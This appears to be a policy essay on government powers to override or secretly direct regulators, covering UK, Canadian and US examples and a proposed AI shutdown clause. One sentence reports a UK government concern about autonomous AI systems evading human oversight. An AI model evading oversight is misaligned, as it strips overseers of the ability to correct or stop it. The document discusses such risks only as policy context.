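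Two countries are not much evidence, and Australia's politicians may simply have been more restrained. Abolishing the override would not have prevented private pressure, as President Trump's attacks on the Federal Reserve show. But the comparison suggests that how often a power is used is a poor measure of how much it matters. It is more useful to ask what a minister would have to disclose to use it, because this determines how effective the threat is in private.

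### The British power dropped in 2022

After Brexit, Parliament moved to give the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority responsibility for many rules that EU legislators had previously written. In July 2022 the Treasury was considering adding a "public interest intervention power" to its Financial Services and Markets Bill. The power would have let the Treasury direct either regulator to make, amend or revoke a rule. Unlike a power to override a central bank, it could have applied to rules that mainly affected a few companies.

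Supporters of the power argued that the EU rules had gone through elected governments and the European Parliament, whereas British regulators would now write them alone. They said that ministers would use it only in exceptional cases of significant public interest. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, opposed the power because investors abroad value British regulators' independence. Sam Woods, who ran the Prudential Regulation Authority, warned that financial rules would loosen and tighten with each change of government.

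The critics had the better case, mainly because the need was hard to demonstrate. Ministers can already change financial rules through legislation, which regulators must follow. Insurers were then lobbying to hold less capital against long-term investments, while the Prudential Regulation Authority wanted to tighten part of the calculation. In November 2022 the government decided to leave that part unchanged and put its reforms into legislation. Ministers therefore overruled the regulator on a matter of great interest to one industry, but they did so publicly and took responsibility.

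That same month Andrew Griffith, the City minister, announced that the government would not go ahead with the intervention power. Under the Act that Parliament passed in 2023, the Treasury can instead require a regulator to review a rule if it thinks this is in the public interest, but the regulator decides what to do afterwards. This power would suit an AI regulator better than an override, because a minister who hears complaints about an obsolete test should be able to require a review but not to dictate the result.

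### Canada's Cabinet and telecoms decisions

Canada's Cabinet has and uses the power to override individual decisions of the telecoms regulator, the CRTC, a kind of power that most countries avoid. Within a year of a decision, Cabinet can change it, cancel it or send it back for reconsideration. Cabinet can act on its own initiative or on a petition, which companies have 90 days to file.

In 2008 a new company, Globalive, paid C$442 million for licences to start a mobile phone service. In October 2009 Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, ruled that it could not operate, because the law required Canadian control and most of Globalive's money came from an Egyptian company. Cabinet reversed the ruling that December, and Globalive opened for business within days. After a rival sued, the Federal Court quashed Cabinet's order in February 2011, but the appeal court restored it four months later.

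Customers gained a fourth mobile company in many cities, as the government wanted. The order was also public and gave reasons, so a court could examine it. But Cabinet had overturned a finding about one company's ownership, which is close to a judge's task, and the decision favoured that company, whose arrival suited Cabinet's own policy.

In a gentler and more recent case, Cabinet told the CRTC in November 2024 to reconsider whether Canada's biggest telecoms companies should be able to sell internet service over each other's fibre networks, as smaller companies could. The CRTC took evidence again and kept its policy in June 2025. Smaller companies asked Cabinet to step in, but in August the government announced it would let the decision stand. Sending the decision back made the CRTC answer a question ministers cared about and left the judgement with the people who had seen the evidence.

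The drawback of the Canadian system is that no important decision is final until Cabinet has declined to change it, so the losing party always has a reason to lobby ministers. If an AI law copied this system, a developer whose model failed a safety test could petition the government immediately, and the government would have a year to change the decision.

### The emergency argument and the AI shutdown clause

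Even people who dislike overrides often accept them in emergencies. A regulator's procedures take months, ministers may have intelligence that the regulator lacks, and a decision that could cause enormous damage either way should be made by someone voters can remove. In 2026 British parliamentarians proposed an override power for emergencies.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put it forward with the help of the campaign group behind ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independent benches sponsored it. According to the text in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations could let the secretary of state order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that one makes available to many people in Britain or to essential services. The order would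 go straight to the operator, with no regulator involved. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- an AI system had caused this or contributed to it, whether or not a person was controlling the system;
- the compromise had a reasonable likelihood of leading to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

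Operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. These duties are the most valuable part of the clause, because an order is of little use if the engineers have never practised carrying one out.

The clause didn't make it into the Bill in the Commons. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords, calling them a "vital safety net" against a runaway system. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". It told the BBC that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former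 OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligent AI to come from the United States, agreed that a British switch would do little.

An order to close a data centre would stop a system attacking from a server near London, which is one possible emergency. The government is right that the power would not work in the hardest cases. If a model running in Virginia attacked British hospitals, a minister could not order the data centre there to close, and copies of a model that anyone can download would survive any order. But these limits are not a reason to go without the power in emergencies where it would work.

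A government with power over an AI developer can shut off access to its models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told MPs in June that the US government had withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model (the debate is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* says the US acted because it feared people could turn the technology into a weapon, and that Britain lost access without warning.

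The British government has shown little general reluctance to hold emergency powers over technology. Its amendments to the same Bill, listed in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would let ministers order a company that runs an essential service to stop using a supplier's products if those products posed a risk to national security. In October it tabled another amendment, on investigating security incidents that involve AI. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes this as very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Ministers thus wanted the power to remove an AI product from an essential service and to investigate why it had failed, but not the power to shut it down at the data centre.

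The clause's safeguards are a mixture of very good and missing, as a comparison with the older override powers brings out.

| Power | What triggers it | What ministers must disclose | When it ends | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England Act 1946, section 4 | The Treasury thinks it necessary in the public interest | Nothing | No set date | None known |
| Bank of England Act 1998, section 19 | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | The order | After 28 days unless both Houses approve, and after three months at most | None |
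| Australia's 1959 procedure | A policy dispute that talks fail to settle | The order and both sides' statements | No set date | None |
| India's section 7 | The government thinks it necessary in the public interest | Nothing | No set date | No direction, but letters in 2018 |
| Canadian Cabinet variation | A petition, or Cabinet's own decision, within a year | The order | No set date | Several times |
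| Proposed AI shutdown order | A compromised network, an AI cause and a catastrophic risk | The order and reasons, within seven days | No set date | Never became law |

The minister would have only seven days to give Parliament the reasons, even if they came from secret intelligence, because the clause has no exception for national security. A government that accepted the clause would almost certainly have asked to add one. The minister would also have to try to arrange a debate in both Houses, but the debate could not end the shutdown, since the clause sets no expiry date and no vote. A data centre could reopen after a review of the incident, but the clause does not specify who would decide that the review was good enough. If officials closed a company's premises or turned off its systems to enforce the rules, the company could ask the High Court for relief, including compensation. The clause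 gives no such right against the original order, though the company could still seek ordinary judicial review.

The larger gap is that the minister would decide whether there is an emergency without having to ask the AI Security Institute or any regulator. A malicious or panicky minister could use the power against a company the government disliked. A bill could follow the 2012 rule for the Bank of England and require the Institute to certify first that an AI system was probably involved. Certification might take longer than an attack allows, so the bill could instead let the minister act first, with the order lapsing automatically unless the Institute confirmed AI involvement within, say, 48 hours.

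With those changes, the emergency argument succeeds for shutdowns, partly because a shutdown can only make the public safer from a model, even when it is a mistake in other ways. Letting a minister stop a dangerous model as well does not weaken the regulator's promise to stop one. A smaller risk is that the regulator would wait for the minister to act, which Parliament could avoid by giving both of them the power.

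The argument for an override is much weaker when the order allows a model to be released. Suppose hostile hackers are attacking the electricity grid, the best defence is a new model that the regulator has refused to approve, and a minister wants to release it within hours. This could happen, and a complete ban on overrides would force ministers to choose between breaking the law and holding back the best defence. But companies would describe many ordinary delays as emergencies, and the harm from a model released by mistake may be irreversible. If Parliament wanted to allow such orders at all, the 1998 Act would be a better template than the 1946 Act, with a narrow trigger and an order that lapses unless both Houses approve it. Parliament could also require the regulator's written objections to be published with the order, as Australia does.

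## National security directions and secrecy

A minister who overrules a regulator or shuts down a company's systems will often cite intelligence that the public cannot see. The AI shutdown clause was unusual in having no national security exemption. British telecoms law has contained such exemptions since 1984, so there is a long record of how ministers have used them.

### Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984

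Parliament passed the Telecommunications Act 1984 to privatise British Telecom. Section 94 let the secretary of state give directions to companies running public telephone networks and to the telecoms regulator, later Ofcom, on grounds of national security or relations with a foreign government. At first the minister only had to think a direction "requisite or expedient" on one of those grounds. From 2003 a direction had to appear necessary, and the minister had to believe it was proportionate.

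Under section 94, the minister had to consult the recipient, then lay a copy of the direction before Parliament. But the duty to lay it did not apply if the minister thought disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or anybody's commercial interests. The minister could also forbid the recipient to reveal anything done under the section. Directions had no expiry date, and no judge or independent official had to approve them. If a minister had secretly directed Ofcom, it would have had to obey even where the direction conflicted with its other telecoms duties, and it could not have told anyone. Ministers have never disclosed a direction to Ofcom, and the known directions went to companies.

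The intelligence agency GCHQ began using section 94 directions in 2001 to obtain communications data in bulk from network operators, and MI5, the domestic security service, followed in 2005. Communications data covers who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Section 94 did not mention data, so a member of the public reading it could not have guessed what ministers were using it for. Theresa May, then home secretary, told the Commons about this use on 4 November 2015, when she introduced a draft of what became the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

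The following July, Sir Stanley Burnton, the Interception of Communications Commissioner, published a review of the directions. In 2015, MI5 officers had made 20,042 applications to look at the data, covering 122,579 items. Burnton published those figures while the collection continued, so they evidently did not need to be secret.

The campaign group Privacy International had already taken the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court for complaints about the intelligence agencies. The case produced four main rulings.

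- In October 2016 the Tribunal accepted that the words of section 94 were broad enough to cover bulk data. But it ruled that the collection had breached the right to privacy until 4 November 2015, because the public had no way of knowing the rules and oversight was inadequate. It found the collection compatible with human rights law from that date.
- In July 2018 it ruled that most of the directions given for GCHQ between 2001 and 2012 were unlawful. Foreign secretaries had signed orders so general that GCHQ officials, instead of the minister, chose which data the companies had to hand over.
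- In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice, answering a question from the Tribunal, held that EU law did not allow a government to make companies hand over everybody's traffic and location data indiscriminately, even for national security.
- In July 2021 the Tribunal declared section 94 incompatible with EU law.

The 2016 ruling offers something close to a controlled comparison of the same practice before and after disclosure. MI5 and GCHQ were collecting the same data under the same section on 3 and 5 November 2015. In between, the government admitted the practice and published its rules for handling the data, which was enough to make the collection lawful under the human rights convention. The 2018 ruling is more directly about directions. A minister who signs a direction that leaves others to decide what it requires has made an elementary legal mistake, which any lawyer who saw the document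 could have pointed out. Because the directions were secret, nobody outside government could challenge the mistake, and it lasted about eleven years.

The Investigatory Powers Act repealed section 94 and replaced it with warrants and notices that a judicial commissioner must approve.

### Section 5 of the Communications Act 2003

Section 5 of the Communications Act 2003 applies only to Ofcom, and only to its work on networks and radio spectrum. In that work, Ofcom must follow any direction the secretary of state gives for national security, foreign relations, international obligations, public safety or public health. The minister needs a separate power, in section 132, to order Ofcom to suspend a company's right to run a network, and must have reasonable grounds for using it.

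The minister must publish a direction under section 5 unless publication would harm national security or foreign relations. This improves on section 94, which also allowed ministers to withhold directions to protect commercial interests. Its weakness is that a minister who withholds a direction doesn't have to announce that it exists. In 2023 Parliament fixed this for directions about Ofcom's online safety codes by requiring a public notice of any secret direction, but it left section 5 unchanged.

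### Huawei and the vendor directions of 2021

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets the secretary of state restrict telecoms network companies' use of risky vendors. The secretary of state first issues a notice designating a vendor as a risk, after considering such matters as its ownership, where it makes its equipment and the equipment's quality. The secretary of state can then direct network companies to limit, remove or stop buying that vendor's products. Both the notice and the direction must be necessary for national security, and the direction must also be proportionate. The secretary of state must consult the vendor and the network companies where practicable, and lay the documents before Parliament, with exceptions for national security.

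The minister can order Ofcom to collect information on whether companies are complying and to report back, but Ofcom doesn't decide which vendors are risky. Companies that disobey a direction face fines of up to 10% of turnover.

The Act followed a long argument about the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. In January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and to cap its share of the rest at 35%. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for Huawei's future equipment. In July Oliver Dowden, then the culture secretary, told MPs that companies would have to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove all of it by the end of 2027. He expected this to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to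 £2 billion.

In October 2022 the government issued a formal notice designating Huawei and directed 35 network companies to follow the timetable. It published both documents with its reasons, including the risk that Chinese law could oblige Huawei to help Beijing's intelligence services. Consultation led the government to give companies that needed more time to replace equipment in the core of their networks until the end of 2023, about eleven months longer than the draft allowed.

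Ministers named Huawei, publicly accused a foreign state and explained their reasons, and the power still worked. Secrecy would have been very hard, since 35 companies and their engineers had to know which equipment to remove. But Huawei was an easy case for openness because the suspicion was already public, the removal would take years, and there was no intruder to warn.

### Online Safety Act, section 175

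Section 175 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the secretary of state use publicity to counter threats to national security or to the health or safety of the public. The minister must have reasonable grounds for believing that such a threat exists. The minister can then direct Ofcom to prioritise countering it, for a set period, in its media literacy work, which helps people judge what they find online. The minister can also direct Ofcom to make one company, or every company under the Act, state publicly what it is doing about the threat.

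The minister must publish reasons for a direction if the threat is to health or safety, but not if it is to national security. This exception matters less here than elsewhere because the public would still see the companies' statements. An AI law could adopt this power at little risk. If hackers were using a particular model to break into hospitals, a minister could have the regulator demand a public answer from the developer within days. A minister with bad motives could use the power to embarrass a company, but not to let a dangerous model past the regulator.

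### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would spread this kind of control well beyond telecoms. It would update the NIS Regulations of 2018, which require operators of essential services such as energy, water, transport and health to protect their computer systems. It would also extend those rules to data centres and to larger firms that run IT for other organisations.

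MPs passed the Bill on 16 June 2026, according to Parliament's list of Bill papers, and the government then added a good deal to it in the Lords. The Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the Bill as progressing through Parliament, so its powers were not yet law. Even after royal assent, the power over regulators will not take effect until ministers make regulations to start it. The Lords' new clauses also changed the numbering, so the power that MPs debated as clause 53 may have a different number in the Act.

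Under that power, the secretary of state can direct a regulator in its work under the NIS Regulations. The UK government's March 2026 factsheet, *Power to direct regulators*, lists five regulators that could be directed: Ofcom, the energy regulator Ofgem, the Civil Aviation Authority, the Information Commission and Scotland's drinking water regulator. Regulators inside other government departments or the devolved governments are exempt. The minister must judge that a direction is necessary for national security and proportionate to the risk. This includes considering whether a milder measure would be enough and what the economic cost would be. The regulator has a deadline to comply.

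The government's examples all involve raising standards quickly. If a hostile state invaded one of Britain's partners, the minister could tell regulators to update their guidance so that companies prepared for more cyber-attacks. There is a real need for a faster process, because a regulator that consults on new guidance in the usual way might take most of a year.

But a direction can also require a regulator to "refrain from taking" an action. This would sometimes be sensible. Ofcom would regulate data centres under the Bill, and if GCHQ were secretly watching an intruder inside one, a minister ought to be able to postpone an Ofcom inspection that would scare the intruder off. The same wording, though, could cover an order not to act against a data centre because its owner is training a model that the armed forces want. The government's account does not limit the power to directions that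 make companies safer.

The minister must lay a copy of each direction before Parliament unless this would be contrary to the interests of national security. The copy can leave out details that would endanger national security or unreasonably harm someone's commercial interests. Under the national security exemption, the minister can withhold the whole document, including the fact that it exists. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53* (2026) records an argument against such secrecy from Kanishka Narayan, the minister who defended the power. He told MPs in February that although every direction has to be necessary for national security, "it does not follow" that public knowledge of it would do any harm. He expected Parliament to see many of them.

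Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, wanted a firmer commitment. He asked Narayan to confirm that Parliament would have some mechanism for scrutinising directions even when ministers had redacted them, and Narayan agreed. Two weeks later Spencer raised a point of order because Narayan had since qualified that answer in a letter. Spencer had also asked what part the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, would play. A promise of "some mechanism" gives Parliament very little assurance if the Bill doesn't name one, since the minister who withholds a direction also decides whom to tell about it.

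### The vendor powers of August 2026

On 24 August 2026, with the Bill in the Lords, the government tabled 64 amendments about risky suppliers, adapting the power it used on Huawei. A minister could direct an organisation to stop buying a vendor's goods or services, or to modify, disable or remove what it has already installed. The minister could do this only if a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from using the goods or services, and the direction is necessary and proportionate.

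The range of possible recipients is much wider than in telecoms. The House of Lords list of amendments covers companies under the NIS Regulations, anyone who carries on an essential activity, and anyone who provides essential goods or services. Ministers would name them in regulations, which both Houses normally have to approve first. In an urgent case ministers could make the regulations and seek approval afterwards. In its memorandum to the Lords' delegated powers committee, DCMS argues that this is justified because intelligence can emerge faster than Parliament can meet, and new legislation would be slower still. DCMS also promises that ministers won't use the vendor power until they have set statutory time limits for decisions.

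*UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) compares the amendments with the telecoms law. Ministers would no longer have to designate a vendor publicly before acting against it, or send it a copy of the direction. On national security grounds, they could skip consulting the vendor and the recipient, and they could forbid the recipient to talk about the direction. A company that officials did consult could also be unable to say so.

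The amendments also add two safeguards that the telecoms law lacks. Ministers must publish a notice of each direction and its recipient, although they can withhold details. They must also report to Parliament each year on how many directions they gave, in which sectors, and how many they later changed or revoked. An annual count would have been very useful in the years of section 94, when nobody outside government knew that ministers had given any directions.

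I still think this is a bad trade for the vendor. Unlike Huawei, which knew the case against it, a developer could lose the hospitals using its model and never learn that a minister's order was the reason, so it couldn't challenge the order.

In August the government had not decided whether DCMS or the Cabinet Office would use the power, so the amendments allow either. If the Cabinet Office gets it, one department would contain both the AI Security Institute and the minister who can secretly order hospitals and power stations to stop using a model. The minister could easily get good technical advice, but the only public body able to contradict the minister about a model would work for the same department.

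| Power | Who can receive a direction | Test | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 94, 1984 (repealed) | Ofcom and public network operators | Necessary for national security or foreign relations, and proportionate (from 2003) | Parliament, unless the minister withholds it; no notice that a secret direction exists |
| Section 5, 2003 | Ofcom | For national security, foreign relations, international obligations, public safety or public health | The public, unless the minister withholds it; no notice |
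| Telecoms vendor directions, 2021 | Public telecoms companies | Necessary for national security and proportionate, about a designated vendor | The vendor, and Parliament unless the minister withholds it |
| Online Safety Act, section 175 | Ofcom | Reasonable grounds for believing in a threat to national security or public health or safety | The public, through the companies' statements |
| The Bill's power over regulators | Five named regulators | Necessary for national security and proportionate | Parliament, unless the minister withholds it |
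| The Bill's vendor power, as tabled in August 2026 | Essential services and their suppliers | A risk that arises or could arise, with a necessary and proportionate response | The public learns who received it, but perhaps never which vendor it concerns |

### The October clause on AI

Narayan told MPs on 12 October 2026 that the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He said Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) included autonomous systems evading human oversight among these threats, and said the government would look at how to identify and report near misses.

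A week later the government tabled its amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and stopping them from recurring, with regulations and an industry consultation to follow. The government also promised to limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

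Smith objected that ministers had introduced the clause at the last stage where the Lords could make substantial changes, leaving about one day for real scrutiny. More importantly, she explained that the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or data centre could come within the Bill as a critical supplier, wherever in the world it is. She fears that this will discourage companies from offering their models in Britain, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain compared with the United States, against 11% in the EU. The gap between Britain and the United States predates the clause, so it shows that developers respond to regulation but not how much this clause would add.

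Her complaint about the timetable is harder to answer. MPs had finished with the Bill in June, before the government proposed the vendor powers or the AI clause, so they had no chance to debate either until 24 November. Narayan had announced the policy only a week before the clause appeared, and most of the detail will be in regulations that MPs cannot amend.

If ministers use the clause to add the investigation of AI incidents to the NIS functions of one of the five regulators, the Bill's power to direct regulators will probably extend to that work. Even without an AI Act, a minister could then order the regulator, on national security grounds, to start, narrow or stop an investigation into a frontier developer, and could withhold the order from Parliament.

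### What the Lords committees objected to

The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *7th Report* (2026) appeared on 21 July, a month before the vendor powers. This Lords committee checks whether bills give ministers too much power to legislate. In September, Lord Clement-Jones turned two of its recommendations into amendments. Both recommendations concerned clauses that would let the secretary of state amend the Act by regulations. One clause would let ministers change the consultation and parliamentary scrutiny required for a code of practice, and the other would let them change what their own reports on the cyber legislation must cover.

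Parliament learns from reports whether a power is working, and a minister who can change what a report must cover can drop an awkward subject. The two powers sound technical, and the government could reasonably say that reporting requirements go out of date. Clement-Jones's amendments would have deleted both. He and others also wanted a report every three years instead of every five, and Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom proposed every two.

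The Lords' Constitution Committee reported on the Bill on 1 July. Its page lists the minister's response under 20 October, the day after the AI amendment, and the committee and the minister were still exchanging letters at the end of October.

### The case for secrecy

Another UK government factsheet on the Bill describes the threat that best explains why ministers want to act quietly. In February 2024, the United States announced that hackers backed by China had entered and remained in the networks of American water, energy and transport companies, possibly to prepare for later attacks. If British intelligence found that the same hackers had entered several water companies through one piece of software, the minister would want every water company to look for them immediately.

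If a minister's direction to the drinking water regulator about hackers in water companies were public, the hackers would learn that they had been found and which way in to stop using. They would also know roughly how long they had left, and might cut off the water while they still could. Hiding the details might not be enough. If a foreign intelligence service had only one operation in British water companies and read that the minister had just given the regulator a secret direction, it would know what the direction was about.

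Protecting the source may matter even more. The tip could have come from a person inside the foreign service, whom an announcement might expose, or from an ally that shared it on condition that Britain showed it to nobody else. If Britain breaks that condition, the ally may not share its next warning.

Some reasons for keeping a direction secret last longer with AI. A software flaw is safe to discuss once the company has fixed it. But if testers find that a model anyone can download gives real help with making a pathogen, nobody can recall the copies, so an explanation of exactly what the model can do would still be useful to a terrorist years later. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a direction may also identify a company without naming it.

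Outsiders also can't easily tell when secrecy has worked, because an attack that fails quietly doesn't make the news. So in some cases even the existence of a direction should stay secret for a while, and a law that always required immediate notice would make some directions useless.

### Which details need hiding

Governments can safely publish the legal basis for a power, the number of directions in force and the type of action they require. For more than a decade, the UK government treated its bulk data collection as too sensitive to admit, but it admitted the practice in November 2015 and continued it. Some suspects may have changed their habits as a result, but ministers asked Parliament to renew the power the next year, which they would probably not have done if the admission had made it useless.

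The existence of a particular direction should normally be public too, with a delay if an operation is under way. Ministers have tended to claim more secrecy than they need. In April 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal refused the Home Office's request to hide the bare facts of Apple's challenge over access to encrypted iCloud data, because it did not accept that revealing them would damage national security. According to Martin, security officials have themselves pushed for more openness in such cases. In the water example, secrecy is needed only until the companies have removed the intruders, which might take weeks. The law could let the minister withhold notice for a short fixed period and require a fresh decision to extend it, so that a direction couldn't stay secret for years because nobody had reconsidered it.

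Deciding whom to name is harder, and the August amendments seem to get it the wrong way round. The public notice would identify the water company that had received a direction, but not necessarily the vendor whose equipment was the problem. Naming the company while the equipment is still in place could show an attacker where to look. Naming the vendor would alert a school or small business outside the scheme that it might be using the same product. It would usually be safer to name the vendor early and the company after the work is finished, except where naming the vendor would reveal how Britain learned about the problem. Ministers may also, understandably, want to avoid a quarrel with the vendor's home country, but the government took that risk with Huawei.

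Sources, methods, unfixed flaws and the exact results of dangerous tests need to be kept secret, sometimes permanently, but they are usually a small part of the document. A minister can say that a direction responds to a foreign state's access to water companies without naming the state, the software or the person who reported it. Commercial harm is a much weaker reason for secrecy. A frontier developer could describe almost any mention of its models as commercially damaging, and the Bill's word "unreasonable" leaves that judgement to the minister.

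The public would benefit most from knowing whether a secret direction made the regulator stricter or more lenient, and disclosing this would rarely help an enemy. The arguments for secrecy all concern directions that tighten protection against intruders, but a direction can also make the regulator more lenient. For example, during an attack on the electricity grid, a minister might secretly direct an AI regulator to approve a model it has refused. The minister may be right, and the details of the defence may be properly secret. But without this disclosure, the people affected by the model have no way to find out that the minister made the decision to approve it.

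## Political pressure without a formal direction

Ministers can pressure a regulator without a formal direction by phoning its chair, hinting about reappointment or cutting its budget. Rules on publishing directions don't cover this pressure, and it may leave no such record as a secret direction does in a minister's files, which a court or committee may later read. The best evidence about informal pressure comes from the United States. For most of the past century, its presidents had no accepted power to direct the independent agencies but influenced them anyway, and senators, journalists and historians have documented several cases.

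An American independent agency is usually a commission of about five members who serve fixed terms, with a limit on how many can belong to one party. The president nominates the members, subject to Senate confirmation, and chooses the chair. The two agencies most relevant here are the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

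### The White House and net neutrality

In May 2014 the FCC proposed rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The proposal left room for providers to charge websites for faster delivery. President Obama had chosen the FCC's chair, Tom Wheeler, a fellow Democrat. On 10 November Obama published a statement asking the FCC to go much further and regulate broadband rather like a utility, under Title II of the Communications Act. He added that the decision was the FCC's alone. In February 2015 the FCC did what he had asked, with its three Democrats voting in favour and its two Republicans against.

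Obama made his request in public, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported that two White House aides had also led a secretive effort to shape the policy. Republican Senator Ron Johnson's committee investigated for more than a year. According to Next TV's *GOP*, Johnson concluded that the White House had used undue influence to override the FCC's process, and Wheeler replied that the contacts were not unusual. The Los Angeles Times' *FCC Democrats caved to Obama on net neutrality rules* (2016) reported that Ajit Pai, then a Republican commissioner, said the Democrats had "succumbed to White House pressure".

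Johnson's report accepted that the president and his staff could lawfully argue for a policy. The Justice Department's *Ex Parte Communications During FCC Rulemaking*, a 1991 legal opinion, set out the rule they had to follow. White House officials could press commissioners on a pending rule, but the FCC had to disclose a contact in the public record if it was "of substantial significance" and clearly intended to affect the decision. A commissioner could ask for the White House's views without recording the question. The disclosure rule's weakness is that the people who judge whether a conversation was significant usually took part in it.

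The FCC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, also investigated. His staff reviewed more than 600,000 emails, found no secret deals, promises or threats, and concluded that the FCC had delayed its vote in late 2014 because the legal work wasn't ready. Vice's *Internal FCC Report Shows Republican Net Neutrality Narrative Is False* goes too far in presenting this as a complete vindication, because the investigators also wrote that nothing they found refuted the facts in the Senate report. The two inquiries mostly agreed about what had happened and disagreed about whether it was improper. An email search can find threats, but a chair can learn what the president wants from his statement without being threatened.

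The inspector general's office finished its memo in August 2016 but did not publish it. *Vice* obtained it through a freedom of information request in December 2017, the same month the FCC repealed the rules.

### Executive Order 14215

Before 2025, the White House usually kept some distance from the independent agencies, at least formally. Under President Biden's contacts policy (White House, 2021), staff could discuss pure policy with these agencies without consulting White House lawyers, but were warned that a conversation might become part of an agency's official record.

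President Trump abandoned that distance on 18 February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). The order gives the White House several kinds of control over independent agencies:

- Agencies must send significant draft and final rules to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, before publishing them.
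- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets performance standards for agency heads and reports to the president on how well they meet them.
- OMB can adjust an agency's spending to advance the president's priorities, and can bar spending on a particular activity where the law allows.
- Chairs must consult White House policy staff regularly, submit their strategic plans for clearance and appoint a White House liaison.
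- Employees may not advance a reading of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's without permission, even in court.

The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy, but it covers the Fed's supervision of banks.

The last item could matter a good deal for AI. If a statute let an agency demand "information relevant to safety" from developers, and the attorney general decided that the phrase did not cover unreleased models, the agency's lawyers could not argue otherwise, even though no minister had directed the agency to drop an inspection.

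The order may have made some influence easier to see, because it brings independent agencies under a 1993 order on regulatory review. The 1993 order requires an agency, after publishing a rule, to identify the changes it made at the White House's suggestion. Nothing comparable recorded the conversations of 2014. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found in 2009 that agencies did not always attribute such changes clearly. The requirement also does not cover rules that an agency never finishes or companies it decides not to investigate.

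A 2022 law requires OMB to post spending decisions online. OMB took the database down in March 2025, arguing that it revealed sensitive deliberations, and restored it that August after losing in court. A publication rule can therefore apply to informal control if it covers the tool the government uses to exert it, though enforcing this one took a lawsuit.

### The FCC stops calling itself independent

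In September 2025 Brendan Carr, Trump's choice to chair the FCC, suggested on a podcast that the agency might act against ABC stations over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Within hours two large station owners had dropped Kimmel's show and ABC had suspended it. One of the station owners, Nexstar, needed the FCC's approval for a merger. The FCC had issued no order that the companies could appeal. The show was back in less than a week.

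Republican Senator Ted Cruz called a hearing for 17 December, at which Democratic Senator Ben Ray Luján asked Carr whether the FCC was independent. Carr replied that it was "not an independent agency, formally speaking". The FCC's website had described it as an independent agency overseen by Congress, but within minutes somebody removed the word "independent", according to TheWrap's *FCC Updates Website in Real-Time to Reflect Brendan Carr's Testimony*. Olivia Trusty, another Republican commissioner, also denied that the agency was independent (Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Press FCC Chair for First Time Since Kimmel Controversy*, 2025).

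Carr's reason was that the president can remove commissioners, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. He was right that the Communications Act doesn't protect them from removal. The FCC's independence had rested on custom and a general belief that the courts would protect commissioners, so its chair could disclaim it without a vote in Congress or among the commissioners. The parties had also switched positions, since nine years earlier Pai had accused Democrats of forfeiting the independence that his Republican successor now denied. In *Senate Republicans Flip-Flop on the White House and Independent Agencies*, the Center for Progressive Reform had already accused Johnson's side of inconsistency over the net neutrality report.

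FCC chair Brendan Carr would not tell senators whether he and the White House had discussed using the agency to punish critics, according to NOTUS's *The FCC Chair Says It's 'Not an Independent Agency'*. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, has documented investigations of broadcasters and threats to their licences and mergers under Carr (CPJ, 2025). If the White House asked for any of these actions, no law required Carr to disclose it, and senators could not find out even by questioning him in public.

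### Trump v. Slaughter

Under the FTC's statute, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these causes. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ruled in her favour.

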